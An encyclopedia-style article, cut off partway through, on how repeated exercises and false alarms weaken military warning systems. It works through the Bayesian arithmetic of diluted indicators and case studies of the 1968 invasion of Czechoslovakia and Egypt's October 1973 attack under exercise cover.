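# Desensitizing warning systems through repeated exercises and false alarms

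## How repetition weakens a warning sign

In the study of military surprise, desensitization means that a watcher responds less to a threatening sign because it has often appeared without harm following. An army that masses on a border every spring for eight years, and goes home each time, causes much less alarm in the ninth year than it did in the first, though it is no less able to attack. A state may produce this effect on purpose, by repeating the same threatening exercise, or by accident, because its forces have to train somewhere. In the closely related cry-wolf effect, people believe a warning less, or respond to it less, because earlier warnings proved false. The best-known cases include the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Egyptian attack on Israel in 1973 and the Hamas attack of October 2023. Analysts now worry that China's drills around Taiwan could have the same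 effect.

### What the watchers look for

Governments that fear an attack employ analysts to look for signs of one. In the United States, this became a separate profession in the late 1940s. Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, traces its origin in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) to the early Cold War, and above all to the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when small groups of analysts began to list the things a hostile state would probably do before going to war. She records that North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks, an interagency Watch Committee was meeting to review the signs, and it met weekly for 25 years.

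An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if an adversary is preparing an attack than if it is not, such as a recall of reservists, the movement of units from their home bases to assembly areas, or the army's seizure of civilian lorries. Watchers judge these events against a baseline, the level of activity they treat as normal. This baseline shifts as they redefine normal to match what they have recently seen.

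If enough activity departs from the baseline, analysts may issue a warning. Strategic warning is a judgement that an adversary is probably preparing to attack. It gives no date and can come weeks or months ahead. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is imminent or has begun. It often comes from radar or front-line troops and leaves almost no time to move forces. Grabo holds that only strategic warning is really useful to a political leader, and only if it convinces him.

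The leader has to decide whether to respond. Mobilization, calling up reserves and bringing forces to readiness for war, is expensive and alarms the public. It can also frighten an undecided adversary into striking first. If the leader responds and no attack or other harm follows, the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

Exercises can weaken a warning sign because they involve the same troop concentrations and logistics as preparations for war. An exercise, or manoeuvre, is training in which forces rehearse some part of a war, and a large one may include a real mobilization of reservists and supply convoys. Corporal Frisk's *Exercises and a Lack of Confidence Building Measures* (2016), a blog post on Russian manoeuvres, quotes Lieutenant Colonel Ben-Porat of Israeli military intelligence, who concluded from the Soviet move against Prague that war and manoeuvres differ only in "the last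 stage on the last day".

An attacker who cannot hide an army can offer cover, a plausible innocent explanation for visible military activity. Throughout history the usual explanation has been that the troops are on manoeuvres. Grabo counts this among the "simple and obvious ruses" that lull suspicion, and adds that a ruse can work repeatedly on people who know it.

Observers sometimes find an innocent explanation for a military build-up themselves. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, gives several examples. In 1990 American satellite images clearly showed Iraq's build-up opposite Kuwait, but the American and Kuwaiti governments took it for pressure over a disputed oil field. Stalin interpreted the German concentrations of 1941 partly as bargaining and partly as a sign that Germany feared a Soviet attack. Such interpretations are often right, and every bluff or nervous defensive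 deployment adds to the number of past build-ups that were not followed by an attack.

### The arithmetic of dilution

The standard tool for judging how much a mobilization should worry a watcher is Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Grabo recommends it to warning analysts because it makes them ask how much each piece of evidence bears on what the adversary will do.

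On a hypothetical border, the chance of attack in any month is 1%, and the attacker mobilizes visibly before 90% of attacks. The 90% figure is plausible. Gat lists thirteen twentieth-century wars that opened with a surprise attack, and he finds that in almost all of the land attacks the victim could see the forces massing. Over 10,000 months on this border, there are 100 attacks, and a visible mobilization precedes 90 of them. The other 9,900 months pass without an attack.

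Suppose first that the neighbour mobilizes without attacking in only 2% of quiet months. There are then 198 harmless mobilizations and 90 that end in war. Seeing a mobilization therefore raises the estimated chance of attack from 1% to 90/288, or about 31%, an increase few governments would ignore.

Then the neighbour begins to hold exercises, and mobilizations now occur in 50% of quiet months. This produces 4,950 harmless mobilizations, compared with 90 that are followed by an attack, so the chance of attack after seeing a mobilization is 90/5,040, or about 1.8%.

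The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears before an attack than when no attack is coming. It drops from 45 (90% divided by 2%) in the first case to 1.8 (90% divided by 50%) in the second, even though the attacker's plans are the same in both.

| Quiet months with a mobilization | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack when one appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 31% |
| 10% | 9 | 8.3% |
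| 20% | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 1% |

The first increases in exercise frequency do most of the damage. Going from 2% to 10% of quiet months, or little more than one exercise a year, lowers the figure from 31% to 8%. All further increases together lower it by only about seven more points.

The chance of an attack is still about 11% over any twelve months, and 90 in 100 attacks still start from a mobilization. Mobilization also remains a useful warning sign. When mobilizations occur in half of all months, the chance of attack is about 0.2% in a month without one and some nine times that in a month with one, so ignoring exercises altogether is not justified.

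The calculation crudely assumes that a mobilization is either present or absent and that all mobilizations look alike. Real watchers see details, and some details are common before attacks but rare in exercises. Those details are the main hope of restoring the warning value lost to repeated exercises.

### Four ways the response falls

The arithmetic applies to a watcher who sees everything and reasons well. In practice, responses to a warning can weaken in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

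One way repetition weakens a warning sign is through inattention. Habituation, the psychological form of desensitization, is a weaker reaction to a repeated stimulus, and psychologists have studied it at length in the laboratory. A watch officer who has logged the same armoured column on the same road forty times may only glance at it the next time, and miss that it has brought bridging equipment. The volume of signals makes this worse. Gat cites Roberta Wohlstetter, a pioneer of research on strategic surprise, for the point that thousands of signals swamp an intelligence service before an attack, and that only hindsight separates the ones that mattered from the noise. As the baseline shifts, the whole office stops treating the column as unusual and leaves it out of the daily report.

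Correct reasoning can reduce the response just as much. If an analyst carefully examines a warning sign diluted by repetition and correctly estimates a 1.8% chance of attack from the evidence he has, he needs better evidence rather than a reminder to be more vigilant.

Repeated false alarms also burden the leader who must respond to them. Where harmless mobilizations are rare, a government that goes on alert for every mobilization will have about two false alarms for each attack. At the 50% level it will have 55, and by the 56th its money and patience may be gone, whatever anyone believes about that warning. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* describes the blame a leader faces for acting on a warning that turns out wrong, including a visible loss of political capital, damaged relationships and a reputation for crying wolf. Analysts feel the pressure too. In the autumn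 of 1969 US intelligence saw North Vietnamese troops moving early towards the Plain of Jars in Laos and forecast a major offensive. Analysts repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because their readers had begun to question it, although they had not changed their own minds. They renewed it in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

Some scholars see this gap between warning and response as the central problem. Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* (1982), from the main cases of the mid-twentieth century, that surprise happens because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. Ephraim Kam, an Israeli strategic analyst, compared eleven surprise attacks between 1940 and 1973 from the victim's side. The Israeli army study *Early Warning Revisited* (2025) draws on his idea that surprise begins as a mismatch between what the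 victim expects and what happens, which can arise even when the victim has the evidence. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, cites research concluding that American intelligence gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents pursuing other policies largely failed to take it in. Grabo's account of the Korean War's outbreak in June 1950 is much more critical of the agencies.

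These works establish that warning is often available and often wasted. They are weaker as evidence that the disbelief was foolish, because Betts, Kam and Gat all study attacks that happened. Such a sample shows how often a build-up preceded an attack, which is the 90% in the example above, but it cannot show how often a build-up was not followed by one. That second rate accounts for the whole difference between 31% and 1.8%.

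The last way repetition weakens a warning sign is through forecasters' reputations. Gat reports an image that General Eli Zeira, head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, used to explain why his service had not expected war. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts no war, and for thousands of days the blue parrot is right. On the invented border, a forecaster who says "no attack" every month, without looking at any evidence, is right 99 times in 100 and has a better than even chance of getting through five years without an error. An organisation that promotes people on such a record will promote forecasters like this one, and each false alarm will give the person who dismissed it a little more authority over the next. This can happen even if everyone in the organisation is alert and unbiased.

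### Conditioning, routine training and cancelled attacks

A series of exercises that ends without an attack may have come about in three different ways, which can look identical from across the border.

Repeated exercises are most often routine training. Armies must exercise to be able to fight, and they weaken a neighbour's warning system as a by-product. The neighbour may still suspect a hostile purpose. Heuser, in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings* (2016), describes how Western governments in the early 1980s thought their exercises were obviously defensive, while the Soviet side saw them as possible cover for a surprise attack. So repetition does not always dull observers, at least not those who already expect the worst.

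Deliberate conditioning is rarer. A state that means to attack, or wants the option, repeats an exercise to wear down the defender's response to it. Egypt's exercises along the Suez Canal before October 1973 are the usual example. To show that conditioning was deliberate, historians need evidence of intent from the attacker's side, such as orders or planners' testimony, because a state that simply trained for years and then decided on war would also have held many exercises before attacking. The early exercises cost the attacker money and may put the defender on alert, giving it practice in responding.

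The calculation above assumed a 1% monthly chance of attack however many exercises took place. That assumption no longer holds if watchers suspect conditioning. A neighbour who starts mobilizing every other month for no evident training purpose gives them some reason to raise the figure. If they raise it to 5%, a mobilization at the 50% level implies a chance of attack of nearly 9% instead of 1.8%.

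A warning can also seem false because the attacker cancelled or postponed a real attack. Hitler repeatedly postponed his offensive in the West during the winter of 1939–40, often at the last minute. The deputy to Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, passed warnings of the offensive to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. Grabo stresses that these warnings were valid when he gave them. They looked false only because the date passed without an attack, but they caused such disbelief that neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack that came on 10 May 1940. Bad weather, late supplies and a leader's second thoughts can all delay an attack. According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, analysts also tend to judge an army ready once the big troop movements are over, while supplies are still on the road, so they issue a sound warning too early.

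Counting cancelled attacks as false alarms distorts the record. If 99 of the 198 harmless mobilizations in the border example were preparations for attacks that the neighbour then abandoned, the chance that a given mobilization reflects a real plan to attack is 189 in 288, or about 66%, rather than the 31% calculated from the watcher's records. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects more generally to scoring warnings simply as successes or failures, and the winter of 1939–40 illustrates why. An alert may also cause the cancellation. If the attacker sees the defender's reserves turning out and stands his own troops down, the defender records another false alarm. Grabo observes that a government can rarely prove that good forecasting averted a disaster, because a non-event attracts no attention.

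## Warsaw Pact manoeuvres before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1968

In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies held three large exercises within two months in and around Czechoslovakia, itself a Pact member, and on the night of 20–21 August they invaded. Alexander Dubček had become leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January, and that spring he ended censorship and allowed open political debate, reforms known as the Prague Spring. He took care to assure Moscow of his loyalty to the Pact, because he and his political allies feared a repeat of 1956, when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary.

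### May and June: a threat in the form of an exercise

Soviet preparations began well before the first exercise. Mastny (2005), using archives from both alliances, finds in *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?* that the Politburo authorized preparations for a possible intervention on 4 April and that the defence minister issued the first secret orders on 8 April. Moscow had not yet decided to invade. Later that month Marshal Ivan Yakubovsky, the Pact's supreme commander, toured the allied capitals and told the East German leader that he meant to press Czechoslovakia into hosting large manoeuvres. The foreign troops were supposed to frighten Dubček into giving up his reforms. The Czechoslovak defence minister, Martin Dzúr, tried to postpone the exercise, but Dubček agreed to it on a visit to Moscow on 4–5 May.

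Within days, Soviet troops in southern Poland were moving towards the border. The CIA reported this on 9 May, counted 39 divisions that Moscow could use for an intervention, and judged that Moscow was making a show of force to get Prague to slow down. *The CIA and Strategic Warning*, an essay by agency historian Donald Steury, quotes this assessment, which closely matched what Yakubovsky had told the East Germans.

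On 24 May a communiqué announced Pact exercises in Poland and Czechoslovakia for June. By the end of the month nine divisions and three army headquarters were just north and east of Czechoslovakia, according to the Cryptologic Almanac's *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, an internal history from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. The first foreign troops entered the country on 31 May, almost three weeks early.

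The CIA dates the Šumava exercise to 20–30 June, while the NSA dates its start to 18 June. Officially, it was a command-post and communications exercise, which trains headquarters and signals units. In the scenario that Mastny reconstructs from Polish, Czech, Hungarian and East German records, twenty Western divisions attack by surprise, with up to 483 nuclear explosions. Eight Czechoslovak divisions fail to hold them, but a Soviet-Polish counter-offensive drives deep into the West by the sixth day. The Almanac calls Šumava a dress rehearsal and gives a different scenario, in which the Pact's armies invade Czechoslovakia from three sides while Czechoslovak troops play NATO. Mastny has better evidence for the script, but he also found that the exercise gave assignments to units that Moscow had earmarked for a later move against Czechoslovakia.

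The Soviet troops stayed after the Šumava exercise ended. On 12 July CIA analysts wrote that nobody still pretended these units were leaving on time, and that Prague now had to negotiate their removal. Their memorandum is included in the CIA's *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*. The Czechoslovak defence minister claimed that 35% of the troops had left. Yakubovsky had reportedly already proposed another exercise for August. The analysts concluded that the Soviets had in a real sense already intervened under cover of the Pact.

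### July: a mobilization under the name of an exercise

On 23 July Moscow announced Niemen, a rear-services exercise covering supply, transport and repair. It lasted until 10 August. The Soviet authorities recalled reservists, requisitioned civilian lorries and mobilized forces from Latvia to Ukraine. On 30 July they extended the exercise to Poland and East Germany. Czechoslovak troops did not take part.

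On 2 August, CIA military analysts explained why the Niemen exercise worried them more than the earlier movements. A Pact division could fight for only a few days without a supply organization behind it, and outside Germany the Soviet army kept almost none in peacetime. The divisions that moved in May and June had lacked this support, so the analysts rated those movements mainly as a show of force. Niemen created the missing supply organization through a call-up with no peacetime precedent, and by early August that organization could support twice as many Soviet ground troops in Eastern Europe. Five field armies had moved close to the Czechoslovak border within two weeks, and Soviet tactical air forces nearby had grown by 70%. The analysts concluded that the Soviet high command had finished preparing and could intervene if the political leaders thought it necessary.

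The warning analyst Cynthia Grabo argued in *Soviet Deception in the Czechoslovak Crisis*, published in the CIA's journal in 1970, that the July and August exercises were not genuine. The analysts' work of 2 August supports her claim about Niemen, because the reservists, lorries and supply units involved were the ones an invasion would need. There is much less evidence for her claim about Skyshield, an air-defence exercise over the western Soviet Union that began on 11 August and ended on the day of the invasion.

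A real mobilization does not prove that Moscow had already decided to attack. Mastny finds that at meetings on 22, 26 and 27 July the Politburo set a provisional invasion date in mid-August while still pursuing a political settlement. Moscow could use the same forces to coerce Dubček or remove him. On 25 July, two days into the Niemen exercise, NATO's Political Committee saw no evidence that Moscow had planned recent events as cover for a build-up. Steury, writing decades later, treats the whole series of exercises as designed to mask a build-up.

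The exercise cover seems to have briefly misled some officials in Washington. A memorandum of 25 July to Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, reported that "the intelligence people" leaned towards "this being an exercise". The historian Melanie Brand quotes the declassified memorandum in *Intelligence, Warning, and Policy* (2020). Eight days later the CIA's military analysts judged the preparations sufficient for an invasion.

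### August: the relief after Čierna and Bratislava

From 29 July to 1 August the Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at the border railway station of Čierna nad Tisou. On 3 August the Pact's leaders, except Romania's, met in Bratislava and issued a bland statement of solidarity. The Soviet press stopped attacking Czechoslovakia, and between 7 and 9 August most of the Politburo left Moscow to holiday by the Black Sea. The last troops from the June exercise left Czechoslovakia on about 3 August. According to the CIA's booklet, fear of an intervention then fell throughout the Johnson administration. The agency's weekly summary of 9 August carried the headline "Czechoslovakia Wins Respite From the USSR".

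The troops' departure mattered politically because Prague had spent weeks negotiating for it, but it changed little militarily. On 23 July, Czechoslovak officers had estimated the remaining Soviet force at 5,000 to 6,000 men, about one-fortieth of the number that invaded in August. The departing units stopped just outside the border, and observers noticed that the signs marking their routes into the country were still up.

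Soviet diplomats were told that the two sides had reached an agreement, but the Politburo soon concluded that Dubček was not carrying out what it thought he had promised. According to Mastny, it decided on 6 August to launch a full invasion unless Prague changed course at the last moment, and it gave the final order on 18 August. Steury puts the decision itself on 18 August. On either account, the armies were ready before the Politburo made its final decision, and for more than two weeks Western analysts were watching a force that could invade at any time but had no order to do so.

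The analysts were also short of satellite photographs. American reconnaissance satellites at the time returned their film to earth in canisters, and the CIA did not recover the canister from the one in orbit until after the invasion. Its film showed airfields packed with aircraft, and Soviet vehicles marked with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. Steury argues that the loss mattered little because other sources had already established the mobilization. They had, but the crosses were a better sign of an invasion than anything the analysts had, because an army exercising with its allies has little reason to mark its vehicles apart from theirs. Steury does not say when the satellite photographed the vehicles, so the film might have come too late anyway.

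On 18 August Soviet military radio traffic went silent across Central Europe. Steury writes that signals intelligence reported the blackout and that the blackout signalled the decision to invade. He cites a general military history of the Cold War published in 1999, not a report from 1968, and the NSA's own account of that week remains heavily censored, so it is hard to tell how quickly the analysts who had to interpret the silence learned of it.

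### The warning of 20 August

On the morning of 20 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, met two of his senior analysts. One had a news-agency report that the Soviet leaders had returned to Moscow for an urgent Politburo meeting. They normally spent August at their country houses, and the armies around Czechoslovakia were still on alert. The three men agreed that an invasion was the most probable explanation, and Helms told Johnson so when he saw him that day.

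Johnson disagreed. "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us," he replied. He knew, as Helms did not, that the two governments were to announce on 21 August that they would open talks on limiting strategic arms. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had proposed that date in a letter only the day before. An urgent Politburo meeting was about as likely before such an announcement as before an invasion, so for Johnson it was weak evidence of war. But the arms talks did not explain Helms's other piece of evidence, that nearly 40 Soviet divisions were still on the move.

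At 11 p.m. Central European time Soviet special forces landed at Prague airport. Eleven minutes later NATO's radar operators found that artificial interference had blanked out their coverage of the city. About 20 Pact divisions with 250,000 men crossed the border from the north, east and south, and ten more Soviet divisions moved into the positions they had left. Mastny puts the whole invasion force at half a million.

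NATO headquarters learned of the invasion from the news agencies, and three of the alliance's top officials were on holiday, one of them on a boat without a radio. That evening at the White House, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read President Johnson a message about the invasion. Mastny writes that Johnson chatted cheerfully, returned several times to the summit he wanted with Kosygin, and promised to reply about Czechoslovakia later.

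### Whether repetition dulled the watchers

The American response to the exercises grew stronger until the beginning of August, whereas desensitization should have weakened it from one exercise to the next. In May the CIA saw sabre-rattling, and by 12 July its analysts thought the Soviets had in effect already intervened. On 17 July the agency's Office of National Estimates warned Helms that Moscow might use force rather than let Czechoslovakia abandon communism or the Pact. The 2 August assessment was the most serious. Pact armies had exercised together since 1962, but nobody had seen a peacetime call-up like the one for Niemen, so there had been no series of harmless ones to make it look ordinary.

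Fear of an invasion eased in the first days of August, although the armies around Czechoslovakia had not stood down. An agreement had been reached, the press was quieter and the garrison was leaving, so the intimidation seemed to have worked and to be over. The Soviet leaders' holidays on the Black Sea supported the same impression.

Repetition may still have helped in two smaller ways. In Šumava, foreign troops had arrived under cover of an exercise, put pressure on Prague, overstayed and finally gone home. Anyone who saw the July mobilization as a larger Šumava could expect it to end the same way. The long alert also made readiness useless for predicting when an attack would come. On 19 August NATO's military headquarters noted that Soviet forces could still intervene at short notice, which had been true every day since the end of July. According to the Cryptologic Almanac, Rostow and David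 McManis, the deputy chief of the White House Situation Room, were convinced that an invasion was imminent but felt they knew too little to predict the day.

The evidence for disbelief is stronger. Western officials had decided early that Moscow would hold back. By the end of April the CIA's analysts thought the Soviet leaders had "grudgingly accepted" the reforms, and a cable of 10 May predicted pressure over the summer but no military measures. After Niemen most American analysts still expected restraint, and NATO's experts thought the Soviets would ultimately draw back from force. Moscow had much to lose, since 61 nations had signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty on 1 July and the arms talks were close. A CIA study (1970) judged that the political price Moscow paid was "almost certainly less than Moscow was prepared to pay". Western officials had probably overestimated how much that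 price would matter to Moscow.

Brand attributes the failure partly to cognitive bias, systematic errors of judgement such as fitting new evidence to an existing view. She made that case for the early months of the crisis in a 2019 article. In her 2020 article, she argues that the summer's warnings were neither forceful enough to counter the belief in Soviet restraint nor convincing enough to change policy. In her notes she quotes Grabo's complaint that ominous possibilities buried in long factual texts give a busy reader little warning. On this account, most of the watchers had never been very alarmed about an invasion, rather than becoming less alarmed over time, and the troop movements did not change their minds.

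Steury defends the agency, writing that accurate strategic warning arrived all summer and nobody ever withdrew it, although he concedes that the calm of August may have left much of the intelligence community surprised. On 22 August 1968 Helms also argued that intelligence had done its job, citing the assessment of 2 August as proof. A more modest draft post-mortem from that November claims that the agencies reported the Soviet capability clearly, but admits that they could not report when Moscow was taking the decision or when the troops had their orders.

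Steury mainly asks whether the analysts issued a warning, while Brand mainly asks whether it changed what their readers believed. Steury's claim that nobody withdrew the warning is true of the military reporting, but a headline announcing a respite withdrew much of it in practice. The documents fit Brand's explanation of why Washington was surprised better than Steury's. They also suggest that better writing might not have been enough, because Helms warned Johnson plainly and in person, and Johnson had his own reason to reject the warning.

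### What Prague expected

The Czechoslovak leaders had a different problem from the Western agencies because the troops were on their own territory. They do not seem to have become habituated to the manoeuvres, which they had never taken for routine training, whatever they told the public. Dzúr resisted the June exercise because he thought it would be provocative. The government pressed for the troops to leave, and Prague had repeatedly refused Soviet requests to station forces in the country.

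The talks at Čierna seem to have reassured the Czechoslovak leaders more than anything the armies did. On 1 August they returned to Prague and told their citizens that they had reached an understanding. Mastny judges that each delegation left believing the other would act as it hoped. Dubček had also stayed loyal to the Pact throughout, and he may have thought that this set his country apart from Hungary in 1956, though there is little evidence of what he privately expected. The CIA noticed on 2 August that the Czechoslovak army was making no preparations to fight, which could mean that its leaders expected no attack or that they had already ruled out resistance. On the night of the invasion the party leadership told the army not to resist, and it obeyed.

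Some Czechoslovak Communists expected the invasion because they had requested it. On 14 and 15 August, opponents of Dubček met the Soviet ambassador in secret and promised to set up a new government as soon as Soviet troops moved, but they later failed to do so.

Moscow had excluded the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, from the meetings in May and July where it and its closer allies discussed how to press Prague, and he had good reason to watch Moscow closely. He visited Prague in mid-August and told his Politburo on 17 August that he had found no creeping counter-revolution in Czechoslovakia, so he presumably saw no grounds for the Soviets to invade. Moscow gave the final order to invade on 18 August.

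## Egypt's repeated mobilizations before October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at 14:05 on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur. The Egyptian army attacked under cover of an exercise like those it held every autumn. Unlike Western analysts before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Israelis had watched the same forces gather at the Suez Canal and go home year after year. Israel had also mobilized in May 1973 against an attack that did not come.

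### Israel's dependence on warning

Israel had a little over three million people and could not maintain a standing army to match its neighbours'. It relied on a small standing force and on reservists, who had to leave their jobs, collect their equipment and travel to the front. In the war of June 1967 it had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria, and the Suez Canal had become its front line with Egypt. According to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Gawrych, 1996), a study for the US Army, Israel planned for its standing force in Sinai, about 300 tanks and 18,000 men, to defeat a limited crossing on its own. Against a major offensive, it would also need two reserve armoured divisions. The Egyptian plan sent more than 100,000 combat troops and 1,020 tanks across the canal.

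Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, promised 48 hours' notice of an attack, and every Israeli war plan assumed he would provide it. During those two days the air force was to destroy the Arab air defences while the reserves moved up. But even a partial call-up of 100,000 people took one Israeli in thirty away from ordinary life, so no government could order one every time the Egyptians exercised.

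Israeli military intelligence thought it knew which exercises it could ignore. It relied on a belief later known as the Concept, which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases and missiles that would deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Good sources supported the Concept, and for some time it was right. In January 1972 the Egyptian war minister, General Muhammad Sadiq, told President Anwar Sadat that only a campaign to liberate most of Sinai made sense and that the armed forces were far from ready for one.

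Sadat disagreed because he did not think Egypt could wait five or ten years. He wanted a limited war in which the army would seize a strip of the far bank, hold it under cover of missile batteries on the Egyptian side, and so force the superpowers to take up the dispute. He dismissed Sadiq after a stormy meeting on 24 October 1972, the same month Zeira took up his post. Israeli military intelligence did not notice the change of strategy, and for the next year it judged Egyptian troop movements against a policy that Sadat had dropped.

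### The alarms of 1971 and 1972

Sadat had already lost some credibility by then. He declared 1971 the year of decision, but it ended without a war or a settlement. Penney (2013), a CIA historian, writes in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that Sadat "cried wolf" at many points in the two years before the war by threatening to fight if there was no peace agreement.

The threat looked more specific in late 1972. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records that in November the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported an Egyptian plan to reopen fire along the canal. According to the report, Sadat had told his army to start at the end of December and to prepare for a larger operation afterwards, but he might not go through with it. On 1 December, Prime Minister Golda Meir called in the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, David Elazar, and the heads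 of both intelligence services. No attack came at the end of the month, which seemed to confirm the Concept.

The Mossad's sources may have picked up a real decision to go to war but had the wrong date. Their report reached Meir within weeks of Sadiq's dismissal, when Sadat had just chosen war and his generals were starting to plan the crossing. Nobody on the Israeli side could have known this, and the report was recorded as a false alarm.

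Histories of the war often claim that Egypt mobilized about 20 times in 1973 alone. They usually don't list the dates, and it is rarely clear whether they are counting call-ups of reservists, marches to the canal or formal exercises. In a chapter of Rein's *Weaving the Tangled Web* (2018), the historian Tal Tovy describes large manoeuvres held each spring and autumn from 1968 under the name Tahrir, Arabic for liberation. The autumn exercise of 1973 was Tahrir 41. Two a year since 1968 would make about a dozen, so either the name covered many smaller exercises or 41 is not a running total. The case for desensitization does not depend on the exact figure, since the border example showed that the first few harmless mobilizations weaken a warning sign the most.

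### May 1973

In April 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Egypt was gathering artillery and bridging equipment on the west bank of the canal, and Sadat told *Newsweek* that the time had come "for a shock". Zeira rated the probability of war as very low, because Egypt still lacked the aircraft he assumed it was waiting for.

Elazar and Dayan prepared for war regardless, under an alert named Blue-White. The army set up a new armoured division, moved emergency depots closer to the fronts and revised its plan for fighting Egypt and Syria at once, according to Tovy. At Elazar's request, the government also called up some reservists. Elazar and his deputy, Israel Tal, had said that April, while presenting the army's long-term plan, that they did not expect a war before mid-1977, but they evidently thought an unlikely attack was worth preparing for. Mid-May passed without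 an attack, and the army returned to normal.

Gawrych says only that the call-up came at "great cost to the treasury". Popular accounts usually put the cost at about $10 million. In his memoirs, Sadat attributes to Dayan a complaint about two needless mobilizations in 1973, each costing $10 million, but Tovy's account of the alarms before the war describes only one, in the spring. Other writers give several times as much for the May mobilization. The estimates may differ because some cover only a few weeks' pay for reservists, while others include a new division and forward depots, which would have kept their value after the alarm.

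The political effect was probably larger than the financial one. Zeira had contradicted the chief of staff about whether war was coming, and he had been right. Tovy writes that Zeira's standing in the army rose. According to Gawrych, senior commanders were asking military intelligence few hard questions by September as a result.

A quiet May justified only a small part of this new confidence. Suppose a minister in April was 80% sure of the Concept and gave a 20% chance that Egypt had already decided on a limited war and was waiting for a good moment. If the Concept was right, a quiet May was certain. If Egypt was waiting, a quiet May was still perhaps 80% likely, because Sadat had many other months to choose from. Out of 100 such cases, May would be quiet in 80 plus 16, or 96, so the minister should now be 80/96, or about 83%, sure of the Concept. Counting the quiet December of 1972 in the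 same way raises this to 86%. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a modest gain, because most months would pass without a war under either theory.

### Tahrir 41

On 22 September Sadat and President Hafiz al-Asad of Syria ordered their war ministers to attack on 6 October. The Egyptian army had announced its autumn manoeuvres long before, and the exercise, Tahrir 41, was due to run from 1 to 7 October. Its script had Egyptian forces crossing the canal, destroying the Israeli forts on the far bank and reaching the international border within seven days. Such an exercise called for bridging units, massed artillery and infantry in boats. Tovy adds that the script's ambition reassured the Israelis, who knew that Egypt could not conquer Sinai in a week.

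Much of the assault force was already in place. Five infantry divisions manned defensive positions along the canal all year, so their presence was part of the baseline, and five infantry divisions made the crossing. The army brought up the rest under cover of training. Several times over a period of weeks, convoys carried bridging equipment to different places on the canal, hid some of it there and drove back west. Troops marched up to the sand rampart on the Egyptian bank to train and then withdrew, leaving some men hidden behind it. An observer who saw each column arrive and leave would have recorded routine training unless he had counted the lorries and the men.

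Egypt did not tell most of its officers that the exercise was cover for an attack. Division commanders learned the date on 3 October, brigade commanders on 4 October and platoon commanders six hours before the attack. Until then, nearly everyone whose radio messages Israel might intercept believed he was on an exercise.

The Syrians had less cover for their preparations than the Egyptians, but they also needed less because their army stood within a few kilometres of the Israelis and stayed on alert all year. An air battle on 13 September, in which Israeli pilots shot down twelve Syrian fighters and lost one aircraft, then gave Syria a reason to be nervous or vengeful.

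| Date | What Israel could see | How military intelligence explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | Syria cancels leave, recalls reservists and takes over civilian vehicles | A show of force or, at worst, a grab for part of the Golan |
| 27 September | Cairo Radio announces a call-up of reservists | The annual manoeuvres |
| 30 September | Almost the whole Syrian army is in positions from which it could attack | Defensive, as Syria would not fight alone |
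| 1 October | Tahrir 41 opens with unusually heavy radio traffic and exceptional numbers of troops near the canal | A large exercise |
| 4 October | Egypt announces that it is releasing reservists and letting soldiers go on pilgrimage to Mecca | The manoeuvres are ending normally |
| 4–5 October | Soviet aircraft arrive to evacuate the families of Soviet officials from Cairo and Damascus | No satisfactory explanation |

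Tovy writes that Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and that many of them went home on 4 October. According to Gawrych, the announced release covered 20,000 men. If no others were released, about six in seven of the recalled men were still in uniform two days before the war.

Israel also had warnings that an exercise could not explain. King Hussein of Jordan had told Meir in person that Egypt and Syria were planning an attack, and Israel had information that Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast. Meir was uneasy about the Syrian deployment. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) recounts that she asked in cabinet what had made the Arabs so afraid of Israel, and that the intelligence officers replied that "the Arabs are always apprehensive". That explanation could have applied to any deployment at any time.

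### The review of 5 October

On the morning of 5 October Elazar met his senior commanders, and none of them could explain why the Soviet families were leaving. Gawrych writes that even Zeira's confidence was shaken, until he returned to the belief that Egypt would not fight without a capable air force. Elazar cancelled all leave, ordered the highest state of alert and sent the rest of an armoured brigade from Sinai to the Golan. He did not call up the reserves, because he still expected a day or two of warning.

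Tal wanted to go further. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, he told Elazar that if he himself was wrong, they would have called people up over the holidays and wasted money, which would be a shame but not too bad, whereas if Elazar was wrong, they would face disaster. Tal had thought in April that war was four years away, and like everyone else he had seen May pass without an attack, but neither seems to have made him less alert by October.

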